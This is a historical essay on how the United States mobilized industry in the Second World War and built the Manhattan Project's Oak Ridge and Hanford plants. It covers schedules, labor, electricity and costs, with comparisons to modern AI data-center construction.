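The government had less power over workers than over steel. The War Manpower Commission, which Roosevelt created in April 1942, coordinated recruitment and training but could not draft civilians into factory jobs, assign them to an employer or punish them for leaving. The National War Labor Board ruled on wages and labor disputes outside the railroads. Draft boards could exempt men whose work was important to the war, which gave those men a reason to stay in their jobs.

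High wages also drew many workers to wartime projects. When DuPont began building an explosives plant at Charlestown in southern Indiana, job seekers raised the town's population from 800 to 15,000. There was not enough work or housing for all of them, and many spread into neighboring towns.

Civilian industry lost materials first. The War Production Board issued about 400 orders that banned the use of scarce materials in particular products, such as chrome in car trim and baby carriages. About 350 other orders restricted or stopped the manufacture of whole products, except for military customers. In September 1942 the government decided to ration gasoline nationwide, and in the spring of 1943 it added shoes, meat and processed foods.

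Railroads, mines, farms and workers' housing were also important to the war, but they sometimes received too little because the military took most of the materials. Several locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, because the Army's tank officials did not know about the locomotive shortage.

*The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that, despite these restrictions, total consumption adjusted for inflation rose every year from 1942, while the war's share of output grew from 10 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1943. Almost all of the war output came from economic growth and postponed civilian investment. The United States still had about 5 million unemployed people at the end of 1941, so it could expand war production without taking every worker from another job. The economist Robert Higgs doubts that wartime statistics can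 measure civilian output reliably, partly because the government controlled prices.

### Electricity and Douglas Dam

Making aluminum took large amounts of electricity as well as ore. Smelters of the period used roughly 10 kilowatt-hours per pound, so producing 100 million pounds in three months required about 460 megawatts of continuous power. Alcoa tripled its aluminum production between 1941 and 1943, mainly for aircraft, after the government offered to finance new plants.

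The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, powered aluminum smelters and later the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* reports that TVA's generating capacity rose from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 megawatts in August 1945. The increase was just over a gigawatt in 33 months, or about 370 megawatts a year. By mid-1945 Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of TVA's capacity.

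TVA's best-known wartime project was Douglas Dam in eastern Tennessee. Construction began in February 1942, and TVA closed the gates to fill the reservoir a little over a year later, in February 1943, compared with an average of 8.6 years for large dams. TVA reused much of the design and equipment from the similar Cherokee Dam, which it had just built nearby, so the construction time for Douglas leaves out the work that had gone into Cherokee.

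Officials could also give a customer first claim on electricity. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal supplier in the Northwest, to serve the plutonium plant at Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its other contracts. No such emergency occurred. The order added no generating capacity, so it could have protected Hanford during a shortage only by cutting off other customers.

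### The bomb project's ratings

The atomic bomb project began with an ordinary priority rating, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project.

| Date | Rating or power |
|---|---|
| July 1942 | AA-3 for the whole project |
| 26 September 1942 | Power to assign AAA to individual orders |
| 12 February 1943 | Power to assign AA-1 and AA-2X to individual orders |
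| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X for the whole project |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 for the whole project |

The Manhattan Project's initial AA-3 priority rating helped hide its importance, because most war construction had the same rating in 1942. The Joint Chiefs had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber. On 19 September General Leslie Groves, the project's new head, visited Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, with a letter already written for him to sign. According to the Department of Energy, Nelson resisted until Groves said he would go to Roosevelt. A week later the project received the power to use an AAA rating for anything it could not otherwise get in time. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, one of the project's scientific advisers, called the AAA rating a turning point.

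In early 1943 the project's staff wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric and learned that 80 percent of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating. An AA-3 order would have waited behind nearly all of the company's other orders, so the project raised its order to AAA and got the equipment on time.

The AAA rating kept its value because officials limited its use. The project had to report each AAA rating to the War Production Board and the Army within 24 hours. The project still accounted for 41 percent of all AAA orders by value between October 1944 and February 1945, compared with 23 percent for the rest of the Army. It also obtained thousands of directives that changed factories' production schedules.

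Some orders were late even with the highest rating, AAA. Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker, fell behind on blowers for one of the Oak Ridge plants. The War Production Board froze the production schedule, and the order received a AAA rating in April 1944, but by July the company was still behind and short of machinists. In August the board ordered it to move about 300 machinists from its main factory.

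The project tried to avoid some of these conflicts. It borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in place of copper, which the Army needed for shells. When the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 machine tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. Officers found used ones at a Long Island aircraft factory whose contracts the government was canceling, and posted a man there to stop anyone else from taking them. In all, the project obtained about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

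The project still gained much of its speed by delaying other programs. Its scientists and contractors knew they could get almost anything they asked for, and they often ordered at the last minute. Officials at the War Production Board and in the Army complained repeatedly that these orders disrupted factories and delayed other important work.

By the spring of 1944, the project's own orders were competing with one another. Thordarson Electric, a Chicago maker of transformers and electronic parts, had more than 100 project orders with AAA ratings, and each contractor and Army office told the company that its own order was the most important in the war. Thordarson could no longer use the rating to decide which order to fill first, so Army officers took over its production schedule and ran almost the entire plant for about a year.

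## Oak Ridge: several uranium plants built at once, 1943–1945

The Manhattan Project placed so many top-priority orders partly because it was building several huge plants at once to do the same job by different methods. It aimed to make an atomic bomb before Germany did. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) says Roosevelt approved the first uranium research in October 1939 because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge in 1942, as the work moved from laboratories to construction sites, and hired industrial companies to design, build and run the plants. The project eventually employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $37 billion in 2025 dollars. More than 90 percent of the money went to factories and bomb material.

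A uranium bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two kinds are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 percent, so ordinary refining can't separate them. The alternative bomb material was plutonium, an artificial element that would have to be made in nuclear reactors.

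In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's war research, assigned each method of separating uranium to a different scientist. Ernest Lawrence took electromagnets, Harold Urey gaseous diffusion and Eger Murphree centrifuges, according to *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021). *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* notes that by mid-1942 no reactor worked, and it was unclear whether an industrial gaseous diffusion plant ever would. Roosevelt approved plans for production plants in June 1942. The project later dropped centrifuges but pursued the other methods at the same time, and it built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge in eastern Tennessee.

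### Y-12, where construction outran the drawings

Y-12 used the electromagnetic method. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field that bends their paths. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. Each calutron handles very little uranium, so Y-12 needed a great many, arranged between magnets in ovals that workers called racetracks. "Alpha" tracks enriched the uranium partway, and "Beta" tracks brought it to weapons grade.

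Crews from Stone & Webster, an engineering company, started digging for the first Alpha building on 18 February 1943, when the only approved plans on the site were the foundation drawings, according to the Manhattan District's construction history (1947). The crews were soon building faster than engineers could supply blueprints. They began the Beta building before anyone had formally authorized it, according to *Construction of Y-12*, part of Atomic Archive's online history of the bomb.

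Because they started early, the builders sometimes had no good way to correct a mistake. Test borings had missed a bed of shattered limestone under the third Alpha building. By the time crews found it, the neighboring buildings were well along, and the plant's layout meant this one could not be moved. Workers dug clay and broken rock out of huge crevices by hand, washed the surfaces with fire hoses, laid a concrete mat and pumped cement into the remaining gaps.

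Stone & Webster trained each crew to do a single task and moved it from building to building. This suited the unfamiliar equipment and limited how much each worker learned about the plant. The company set up workshops on the site because outside manufacturers could not keep up with the changing designs. Silver borrowed from the Treasury replaced copper in the magnets, but there was no substitute for the electronic tubes, generators and regulators, and shortages of these were the most serious threat to the schedule.

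In September 1943, before any racetrack had run, Groves authorized an extension that more than doubled the size of Y-12. The first racetrack was ready for trial operation in November, less than nine months after groundbreaking, but it failed almost at once. Atomic Archive's *Shakedown at Y-12* attributes the failure to the lack of a pilot plant. Vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, welds failed and operators made frequent mistakes. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the track down on 15 December, and the coils went back to the manufacturer.

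The next Alpha track started in mid-January 1944 and broke down constantly. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 percent uranium-235, enough to supply laboratory samples and feed the first Beta unit, but far too little for a bomb. The first four Alpha tracks did not run together until April, four months late. When the Beta building opened in March, its calutrons separated the uranium so poorly that engineers had to redesign them.

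The new Alpha buildings in the extension were easier to equip. Designers had changed the racetracks from ovals to rectangles, and crews began installing machinery before the steel frames were complete. The first of these buildings was ready eight months after work on it began. By the winter of 1944–45, nine Alpha and three Beta tracks were running. They still produced less than they were designed to, but better maintenance and chemical processing had made them much more reliable. Y-12 produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month in the first half of 1945, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*.

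The builders needed less than nine months to get a racetrack ready, but about 14 more months passed before the plant made weapons-grade uranium in quantity. Faster construction would have done little about faults that engineers could discover only by running the machines. The plant's estimated construction cost rose from $36.5 million in June 1942 to $301 million in July 1945, though much of the increase was for a far larger plant.

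### K-25, a plant built before its key part existed

K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. A single pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent, so doubling the ratio takes more than 160 passes even in theory. K-25's main chain had 2,892 stages, each with its own barrier and pumps.

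The project authorized K-25 in late 1942, before its process had yielded any sample of enriched uranium. Nobody had a barrier that had fine enough holes, could survive the gas, and could be made in quantity. The barrier was still causing a crisis in the spring of 1944, after steel for the main buildings had started to go up. Oak Ridge's managers had counted on K-25 to supply well-enriched uranium for the Beta tracks at Y-12. They now expected such slight enrichment that the material would have to go through the Alpha tracks first, which needed extensive changes to handle it.

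Work on K-25 began with its own power station. The engineers did not yet know how fast the compressors would have to turn, and an electric motor's speed depends on the frequency of its supply. American power stations run at 60 cycles per second, but K-25's could supply anything from 45 to 65 cycles, and also 120, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. This flexibility let construction start before the compressor design was settled. In the end, every part of K-25 but one could run at 60 cycles.

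Builders broke ground for the power station on 1 June 1943, and its first turbine was in service by 15 April 1944, ten and a half months later. The station's 14 turbine generators had a combined rating of 238 megawatts.

Work on the main plant began in September 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The plant consisted of about fifty four-story buildings joined in a U half a mile long. To avoid setting thousands of concrete piers, engineers leveled the site with carefully compacted soil and built on that. Crews poured the first concrete for the process buildings in October and began raising steel in January 1944.

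The gas would react with dirt or moisture, so a single leak could spoil the process. Builders tested about 100 miles of main piping for leaks. While joining the pipes, they closed off sections of the buildings and supplied them with filtered air. The Manhattan District (1947) says in its volume on K-25 that the builders had to invent leak-testing methods and then apply them on an enormous scale.

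Managers decided to start each section as soon as it was ready rather than wait for the whole plant.

1. They planned to test a single cell of six stages in April 1944, while most of the plant was unbuilt.
2. They would then run one complete building under simulated working conditions.
3. After that, they would start a part of the plant large enough to make uranium with 0.9 percent uranium-235, and add further parts as crews finished them.

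If a test of K-25's first cell revealed a fault, engineers could easily correct it in the thousands of stages still to come. Y-12 had no such test, and its faults appeared in full-size racetracks.

K-25 reached a concentration of 0.9 percent uranium-235 in early 1945, somewhat after the 1 January target. It reached higher concentrations on or ahead of the revised schedule. In August 1943 the engineers had aimed to produce 5 percent material by 1 June 1945, and a year later they had moved that date by only nine days. By April 1945, K-25's output was good enough to replace the slightly enriched uranium from S-50 as feed for Y-12.

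### S-50 and the "69 days"

S-50 stands out among the Oak Ridge plants for its construction speed. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* says that workers built it in 69 days, and other histories repeat the figure.

The plant used 2,142 vertical columns, each 48 feet high, and had almost no moving parts apart from its pumps. In each column, liquid uranium hexafluoride filled a narrow gap between a steam-heated pipe and a water-cooled pipe. The lighter molecules tended to drift toward the hot wall and rise with the warm liquid, so the liquid at the top of the column became slightly richer in uranium-235.

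Scientists working for the Navy had developed the method since 1940. In early 1943 the bomb project's advisers rejected it as a way to make weapons-grade uranium. They calculated that a suitable plant would take 18 months to build and then 600 days to settle into steady operation, so it could produce nothing before 1946. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using the method for only the first small step of enrichment. The product would go to Y-12, and he thought this could raise Y-12's output by 30 or 40 percent.

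Groves approved the S-50 plant on 24 June 1944. Its 21 racks of columns were copies of a Navy pilot plant in Philadelphia, and K-25's nearly finished power station could supply the steam. The columns had to meet very fine tolerances. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant*, 21 companies turned down the order for them.

Published construction dates conflict. The K-25 History Center says ground was broken on 6 July and construction was complete by Halloween, "just 69 days" later, but those dates are 117 days apart. *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, published by the Department of Energy's OSTI, states that Groves gave the contractor ninety days from 27 September. September is probably an error for June, since part of the plant was running by mid-September.

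The 69-day figure matches the time from groundbreaking on 9 July to the start of the first of the 21 racks on 16 September, when about a third of the plant was complete. It does not include any of the design work.

S-50's first rack leaked steam loudly when crews started it, but the manager kept going because of the pressure to get the plant working. The plant produced 10.5 pounds of slightly enriched uranium in October 1944. Leaks forced repeated shutdowns through the winter, and the racks were not all running until March 1945, eight months after groundbreaking. In June the plant produced 12,730 pounds, more than a thousand times its October output.

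The hurry also made S-50 more dangerous than the other Oak Ridge plants, though nobody died there. In September 1944, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia pilot plant, where S-50's first operators were training, and killed two men. Investigators blamed the use of nickel-lined steel cylinders. The Navy's scientists had used them because the Army had taken the nickel needed to make safer, seamless ones.

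### How long the plants took

The times below run from groundbreaking. At Y-12, "useful output" means steady production of weapons-grade uranium, and at the other two plants it means enough enriched uranium to help the next plant in the chain.

| Plant | Groundbreaking | First output | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | By February 1944 (12 months) | About January 1945 (23 months) |
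| K-25 | June 1943 | Early 1945 (about 20 months) | About April 1945 (22 months) |
| S-50 | July 1944 | October 1944 (3 months) | March 1945 (8 months) |

K-25's times would be three months shorter if measured from the start of work on the main plant in September 1943 rather than on its power station. All three leave out the earlier planning. Oak Ridge sent its last wartime shipment of uranium in July 1945, so it took 37 months from Roosevelt's approval of the plans to deliver enough uranium for one bomb.

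S-50 was by far the quickest, but it was also the simplest plant. It consisted of copies of a working design and used steam from another plant. Y-12 and K-25 took almost the same time to become useful. Y-12 began producing within a year and spent the next year getting its machines to work, while K-25 produced nothing until early 1945 and then improved quickly.

### Workers and the town

The Army chose a rural site for secrecy, so it had to bring in nearly all the workers and house many of them. Engineers had to build a town quickly for 30,000 workers, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*. By the summer of 1943, planners had raised their population estimate to 40,000–45,000. WW2DB's *Clinton Engineer Works file photo* gives a peak of 75,000 residents in May 1945, when the Oak Ridge site employed 82,000 people. The town was then the fifth-largest in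 Tennessee, on land that had been farmland three years earlier.

Stone & Webster interviewed about 400,000 people to fill its jobs. Local employment offices soon ran out of candidates, so the company sent recruiters to distant states and offered transport and recreation to attract workers. It competed with the military draft and with other government projects that paid premium wages. It never found enough people with the skills for the most exacting work, and some tasks also required special clearance.

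More than 25,000 people worked on the K-25 site at the height of construction. K-25 was eleven miles from the main town, so a second settlement, which its residents called Happy Valley, grew to 15,000 people. Half the people working at K-25 still had to commute.

Running the plants took another large workforce. Y-12 employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge*. Only scientists had operated calutrons at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, but there were not enough scientists to run the ones at Oak Ridge, so young women, many of them just out of high school, operated them instead.

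### How much electricity Oak Ridge used

Reed showed that Oak Ridge used far less than a seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, the share often given in histories of the Manhattan Project, including Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Reed traced that figure to the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District.

Oak Ridge's highest sustained use during the war came in August 1945, when all its facilities together consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours. August has 744 hours, so the average power was:

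200 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 744 hours ≈ 269,000 kilowatts, or 269 megawatts

American power stations generated about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year between 1943 and 1945, or 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's share was:

200 million ÷ 22.7 billion ≈ 0.9 percent

A seventh of national generation would have been about 4,400 megawatts, more than the capacity of TVA, which supplied the site. Reed suspects that Nichols meant a share of TVA's capacity rather than the nation's, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of TVA's capacity.

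Most of the electricity went to the calutrons at Y-12. The plant used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, an average of only a little over 100 megawatts.

Oak Ridge drew about a quarter of a gigawatt at its wartime peak. The largest AI campus in November 2026 could draw more than four times as much. Oak Ridge is good evidence of how fast a government can build new kinds of machinery, but not of how fast it can supply a gigawatt to one site. That problem arose with the larger enrichment plants of the 1950s.

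### What the parallel methods cost and saved

Building several plants for the same job insures against the failure of any one method. Suppose each method has a 50 percent chance of working in time, and the chances are independent. One plant gives a 50 percent chance of success, two give 75 percent and three give 87.5 percent. If all the plants cost the same, the same money adds half as much to the chance of success with each new plant. A government might still want the third plant if it believes its enemy is close to a bomb.

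None of the three uranium plants at Oak Ridge worked well enough to make the others unnecessary, so engineers connected them. From the spring of 1945, S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 to 0.89 percent, K-25 to about 23 percent, and Y-12 to about 89 percent. According to Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge*, Nichols worked out a complicated schedule for moving material between the plants to get the most from them.

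Even slight enrichment helped, because a calutron can process only a limited number of atoms a day. If 0.89 percent of those atoms are uranium-235 instead of 0.71 percent, the same machine receives about 1.25 times as much uranium-235 (0.89 ÷ 0.71). K-25's product was more enriched and helped far more.

K-25 alone would probably not have supplied a bomb in 1945. Its 1944 schedule called for enrichment to only about 25% uranium-235 by September 1945, two months after Oak Ridge shipped the last of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Y-12 could have made weapons-grade uranium by itself, but more slowly. The official historians estimated that S-50 made the bomb's uranium available about a week sooner. Groves later wrote that he should have built S-50 much sooner and larger, so the project had neglected one of the cheapest methods even while pursuing several.

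In hindsight, Y-12 was the expensive duplicate. It cost $301 million to build, about 15 percent of the whole project's spending. K-25 could enrich uranium more cheaply once it worked properly, and the government shut down many of Y-12's calutrons by the end of 1946, eliminating more than 20,000 jobs. But Y-12 made the final product, and in 1943 nobody could be sure that K-25 would ever have a working barrier.

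Building several plants at once as insurance is most valuable when nobody knows which technology will work. Data center builders know that their turbines, transformers and computers work, but not which will arrive first. The nearest equivalent for them would be to pursue several sources of electricity at once and pay for some that turn out to be unnecessary.

The Oak Ridge plants also interfered with one another. S-50 was designed to use all the steam from K-25's power station, but K-25 needed more of it as each new section started up. The Army bought surplus boilers meant for Navy escort ships and built S-50 its own steam plant, which workers finished on 15 August 1945, the day after Japan's surrender. At Y-12, builders had started a group of chemical buildings, one of them six stories high, to prepare K-25's product for the Alpha tracks. They stopped in June 1945 because K-25 was doing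 well enough to supply the Beta tracks directly.

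## Hanford: a new kind of reactor in under two years, 1943–1944

While Oak Ridge separated uranium, the Manhattan Project built a second group of plants to make plutonium at Hanford, in the desert of eastern Washington State. DuPont, a chemical and explosives company, designed, built and ran them for the Army. The first of Hanford's three reactors, B Reactor, was also the world's first full-scale plutonium production reactor. It started a chain reaction on 26 September 1944, 20 months after the Army approved the site. Its plutonium went into the first nuclear test, in July 1945, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August.

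DuPont had very little experience to draw on. It designed B Reactor for more than a million times the power of Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago, which first ran in December 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*.

B Reactor was a block of graphite more than 30 feet high, with 2,004 horizontal channels for uranium fuel. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some split other uranium-235 atoms, which keeps the reaction going, and others turn uranium-238 into plutonium. After about 100 days, workers pushed the fuel out of the back of the reactor into a deep pool of water. Once the fuel was less radioactive, trains took it to a chemical plant that extracted the plutonium.

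B Reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, and it generated no electricity. About 30,000 gallons of river water a minute carried the heat away, and at design power the water would warm by about 32°C. A modern nuclear power station turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so one producing the same heat would supply only about 80 megawatts of electricity.

The reactor needed electricity for its pumps. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* lists ten river pumps, each able to lift 10,500 gallons a minute by 180 feet. Running all ten would take about 3.6 megawatts plus losses, a tiny fraction of a gigawatt.

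### When construction started

Published start dates for B Reactor differ by four months. The American Society of Civil Engineers gives 7 June 1943, without specifying what began that day, while the Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives October 1943. The October date fits the reactor building, since crews marked out the ground for its excavation on 10 October, according to the Manhattan District. The June date probably refers to early site work, because it falls after surveyors had mapped the area and before crews laid out the first permanent process building there.

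| Date | Event | Months to first chain reaction | Months to full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 1943 | Army approves the site | 20 | 25 |
| 18 March 1943 | Surveyors begin laying out the reactor areas | 18 | 23 |
| 7 June 1943 | Earlier published start of construction | 16 | 20 |
| 27 August 1943 | Crews break ground for B Reactor's water plant | 13 | 18 |
| 10 October 1943 | Crews mark out the reactor building | 12 | 16 |
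| February 1944 | Crews start on the reactor itself | 7 | 12 |
| 26 September 1944 | First chain reaction | – | 5 |
| 25 December 1944 | First irradiated fuel leaves the reactor | – | 2 |
| 2 February 1945 | First plutonium reaches Los Alamos | – | – |
| February 1945 | B Reactor reaches full power | – | – |

October 1943 is the best starting date for comparing B Reactor with modern reactors, whose official construction time starts with the first major pour of concrete. By that measure, DuPont took less than a year to start its reactor, while reactors in China take five to six years. But B Reactor was a simpler machine, with no turbines or high-pressure steam. Counting from October also leaves out seven months of surveys, roads and waterworks. Hanford's first delivery of plutonium came nearly 32 months after Roosevelt approved the production plants in June 1942. Oak Ridge took 37 months from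 the same approval to deliver enough uranium for a bomb.

Choosing the site took only a month. Franklin Matthias, the Army engineer who later ran Hanford, set out with two DuPont engineers on 16 December 1942. They looked at six places in three states, and General Groves approved their choice on 16 January. Hanford was remote and had firm ground, plenty of cold water and a long building season.

Hanford also had electricity already available from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, and builders could use existing local power lines from the start. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, work on K-25 had to begin with a power station.

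### Building around an unfinished design

In late 1942 DuPont's engineers still ranked water last among four possible coolants, behind helium, heavy water and bismuth, according to Atomic Archive. They changed their minds after Fermi calculated that the reactor would have more neutrons to spare than expected, which made water more practical even though it absorbs some of them. DuPont's designers began work on 1 February 1943 and finished the last drawings in March 1945, according to the Manhattan District. Builders completed the site that month.

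DuPont started with the work that depended least on the reactor's design. Crews improved roads and railroads, built a camp and began the water plant while engineers were still designing the reactor. In April 1943 DuPont got a railroad company's permission to repair its tracks, about three months before the government acquired them. Trains eventually brought 40,000 carloads of material to the site.

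In the summer of 1943, DuPont had too few workers and drawings to build everything at once, so it stopped work on the chemical separation plants and moved their crews to B Reactor. At the end of the year, the first separation area was only 3 percent complete. The delay did little harm because the plants would have nothing to process until the reactor had run for about three months. Crews finished the first two separation buildings by December 1944, in time for the first fuel from B Reactor on Christmas Day.

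The reactor buildings required about 1,200 drawings, not counting revisions. In early 1944 DuPont sent designers from its headquarters in Delaware to the reactor areas and let them approve minor changes on the spot. Crews also began assembling B Reactor under a temporary cover before its building was complete. Dirt could spoil the graphite, so they blew filtered air into the building and vacuumed each layer of blocks. They had to place the blocks to within a few thousandths of an inch.

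DuPont ordered many materials before it had finished designs. Manufacturers normally waited for drawings before buying metal for a job, but for the separation plants, DuPont bought a special stainless steel months ahead and supplied it to the manufacturers. The Manhattan District estimated that this saved at least three to four months. The risk was small because the plants would clearly need a lot of stainless steel pipe, even if nobody yet knew where all of it would go, and they eventually used about 700,000 feet. DuPont also paid two California pipe makers about $100,000 extra to work overtime and on Sundays and to make the parts in the order that builders needed them.

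Even so, late equipment delayed the B Reactor building by three weeks. For example, an elevator cab for the side of the reactor where the fuel came out arrived late because it needed so much testing. To speed delivery, the railroad altered the couplings and hoses on a freight car so that a passenger train could pull it.

### What the pilot plant could test

DuPont wanted a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, although Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago scientists, saw no need for a reactor there. DuPont got its way, and the X-10 reactor began making plutonium in November 1943. By then crews had marked out the B Reactor building at Hanford, so it was too late for X-10 to guide the basic design. X-10 was also cooled by air and ran at much lower power than B Reactor.

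X-10 was more useful for the chemistry. Hanford's designers planned to use bismuth phosphate to carry plutonium through the separation plant. Tests at Oak Ridge showed that it worked badly in the later stage that concentrated the plutonium, so DuPont switched that stage to lanthanum fluoride. Because of its experience building X-10, the company also decided to cut Hanford's graphite blocks on site. Workers tested samples of the graphite in a small reactor at Hanford before using it in the production reactors.

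### The xenon shutdown

X-10 did not warn anyone of the problem that nearly stopped B Reactor.

1. Just after midnight on 27 September 1944, operators ran B Reactor at a higher power than any earlier reactor had reached, though still only a fraction of its design power.
2. About three hours later, the power began to fall for no obvious reason.
3. By the evening of 28 September, the chain reaction had stopped.
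4. The next morning the reaction started again, climbed to its previous level and then faded as before.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very readily. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours. The xenon built up gradually and absorbed neutrons that would otherwise have split more uranium. When the reaction stopped, the xenon slowly decayed away, and the reaction could start again and produce more of it. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for xenon to cause serious trouble.

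To keep running at a steady power, a reactor must produce at least as many useful neutrons in each generation as in the one before. Suppose every 100 lead to 102 in the next generation, and the operators use control rods to absorb the extra two. If xenon absorbs three, only 99 remain even with the rods pulled out, and the reaction dies away. With more uranium in the reactor, 100 neutrons might lead to 105, which would leave 102 after the xenon absorbed three.

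B Reactor had room for more uranium because DuPont's engineers had built 2,004 fuel channels, a third more than the 1,500 in the original design. Some of the scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious. Workers could now fill the extra channels with uranium, which supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. The reactor reached full power less than five months after it first shut down.

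Without the extra channels, DuPont would probably have had to rebuild the reactor, and radiation would have made many of its parts impossible to work on. Crews had taken about seven months to build and equip the reactor. If a rebuild had taken as long and the first plutonium had followed four months later, it would have reached Los Alamos around September 1945, after Japan's surrender.

DuPont had not predicted the xenon problem, but the extra channels helped because more uranium could make up for any shortage of neutrons. They would not have helped with a leak or a fault in the chemical plant.

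Such design margin is most valuable when there is no time to test. Suppose spare capacity adds a month to a project, while leaving it out risks a seven-month rebuild. The extra month is worthwhile if the chance of needing the capacity is more than one in seven. That chance may be small for a proven design, but it could easily be higher for a machine that nobody has run at full power. A data center's owner might similarly leave room for extra power and cooling, since the next generation of chips may need more of both.

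### Finding workers and keeping them

Hanford's workforce averaged about 22,000 and peaked at 45,090 on 21 June 1944. To reach that peak, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, more than twice the peak workforce. Recruiting a worker and getting them to the site cost about $52 on average.

The Department of Labor set Hanford's wage rates in February 1943 after studying pay in the Northwest. DuPont's newspaper advertisements offered an "attractive scale of wages" for an unspecified war construction project, according to Hagley's *DuPont's Hanford Engineering Works*. Posters advertised rivers, mountains and fishing, but recruits arrived in a desert. A speaker in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford Construction Camp* jokes that they got off the train only because it arrived at two in the morning, when it was too dark to see the landscape.

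Matthias reported that about 10 percent of Hanford's workers left each month in the early phases, and a separate study found that about half of those leaving had been there four weeks or less. Summer temperatures reached 110°F, and there was little to do outside work. So many people quit after dust storms that workers called the dust "termination powder".

The camp housed about 50,000 people at its peak, in barracks, huts and trailers. Building it took workers away from the reactors, but DuPont could not bring in more workers without more beds. In January 1944 the project began buying prefabricated huts that each held ten people, which let some builders return to the plants. Moving people around the site took more than 800 buses.

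In September 1943 DuPont extended the standard working week from 48 hours to 54. Some people in the reactor areas worked at least ten hours a day, seven days a week, for three or four months. Starting in November, workers with good attendance could get their train fare to Hanford repaid after four months, and their fare home after three more.

These incentives did not bring in enough skilled workers. In July 1944 the government and the electricians' union agreed that electricians could leave less urgent jobs for 90 days and return without losing their seniority. The Army also released 198 enlisted plumbers and pipe fitters to work at Hanford for civilian pay. The Manhattan District believed this helped convince other workers that the job was important. The plant might not have been finished on time if unions had not let some workers do jobs normally reserved for other trades. Only about one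 working hour in 8,400 was lost to strikes and other stoppages.

Twenty people died building Hanford, fewer than a third of the number expected at the industry's national average rate. The work was hard and the hours long, but DuPont does not seem to have gained its speed by neglecting site safety.

Black men made up about 14 percent of the workers and mostly had low-skilled jobs, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. DuPont's contract banned racial discrimination, but the camp housed Black and white workers separately. The Manhattan District wrote that Black workers had asked for this. Work crews were also segregated, usually under white foremen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *On the Job*. *On the Job* also describes a woman whom the project turned down for work in her trade. Such discrimination probably worsened the shortage of skilled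 workers.

### What the speed cost, and who paid

Early in 1943 the government used its war powers to take about 600 square miles of land. Around 1,500 residents had 30 to 90 days to leave. The government's payments left out the value of crops, equipment and property improvements, and many owners went to court for more. Matthias settled cases out of court because he valued time more than money. The Army also barred several Native American tribes from land they had always used. The Wanapum lost their home on the river and later all access to their traditional fishing places.

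Secrecy both helped and hurt the schedule. People who did not know the project's purpose could not easily argue against it. But workers needed security clearance before they could help build the reactors, and recruiters could not explain why the job mattered. In the fall of 1943 Matthias and DuPont's project manager visited regional labor officials and showed them secret letters from an admiral and the Under Secretary of War to persuade them to send workers.

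DuPont was very reluctant to take on such a large and uncertain project, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The company began work under an informal letter agreement, and the two sides wrote down the full scope of the job about nine months later, in September 1943. Its cost-plus contract paid a fee of only one dollar. DuPont assigned about 90 percent of its wartime construction organization to Hanford, so the project started with experienced managers and engineers, though other war plants could have used them.

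Building Hanford cost $343 million, or more than $6 billion in 2025 dollars. Cleanup has already cost $65 billion, and the Department of Energy's latest estimate, from April 2025, is that the remaining work will cost another $364 billion to $589 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. The department expects active cleanup to last until 2086 and monitoring until 2100.

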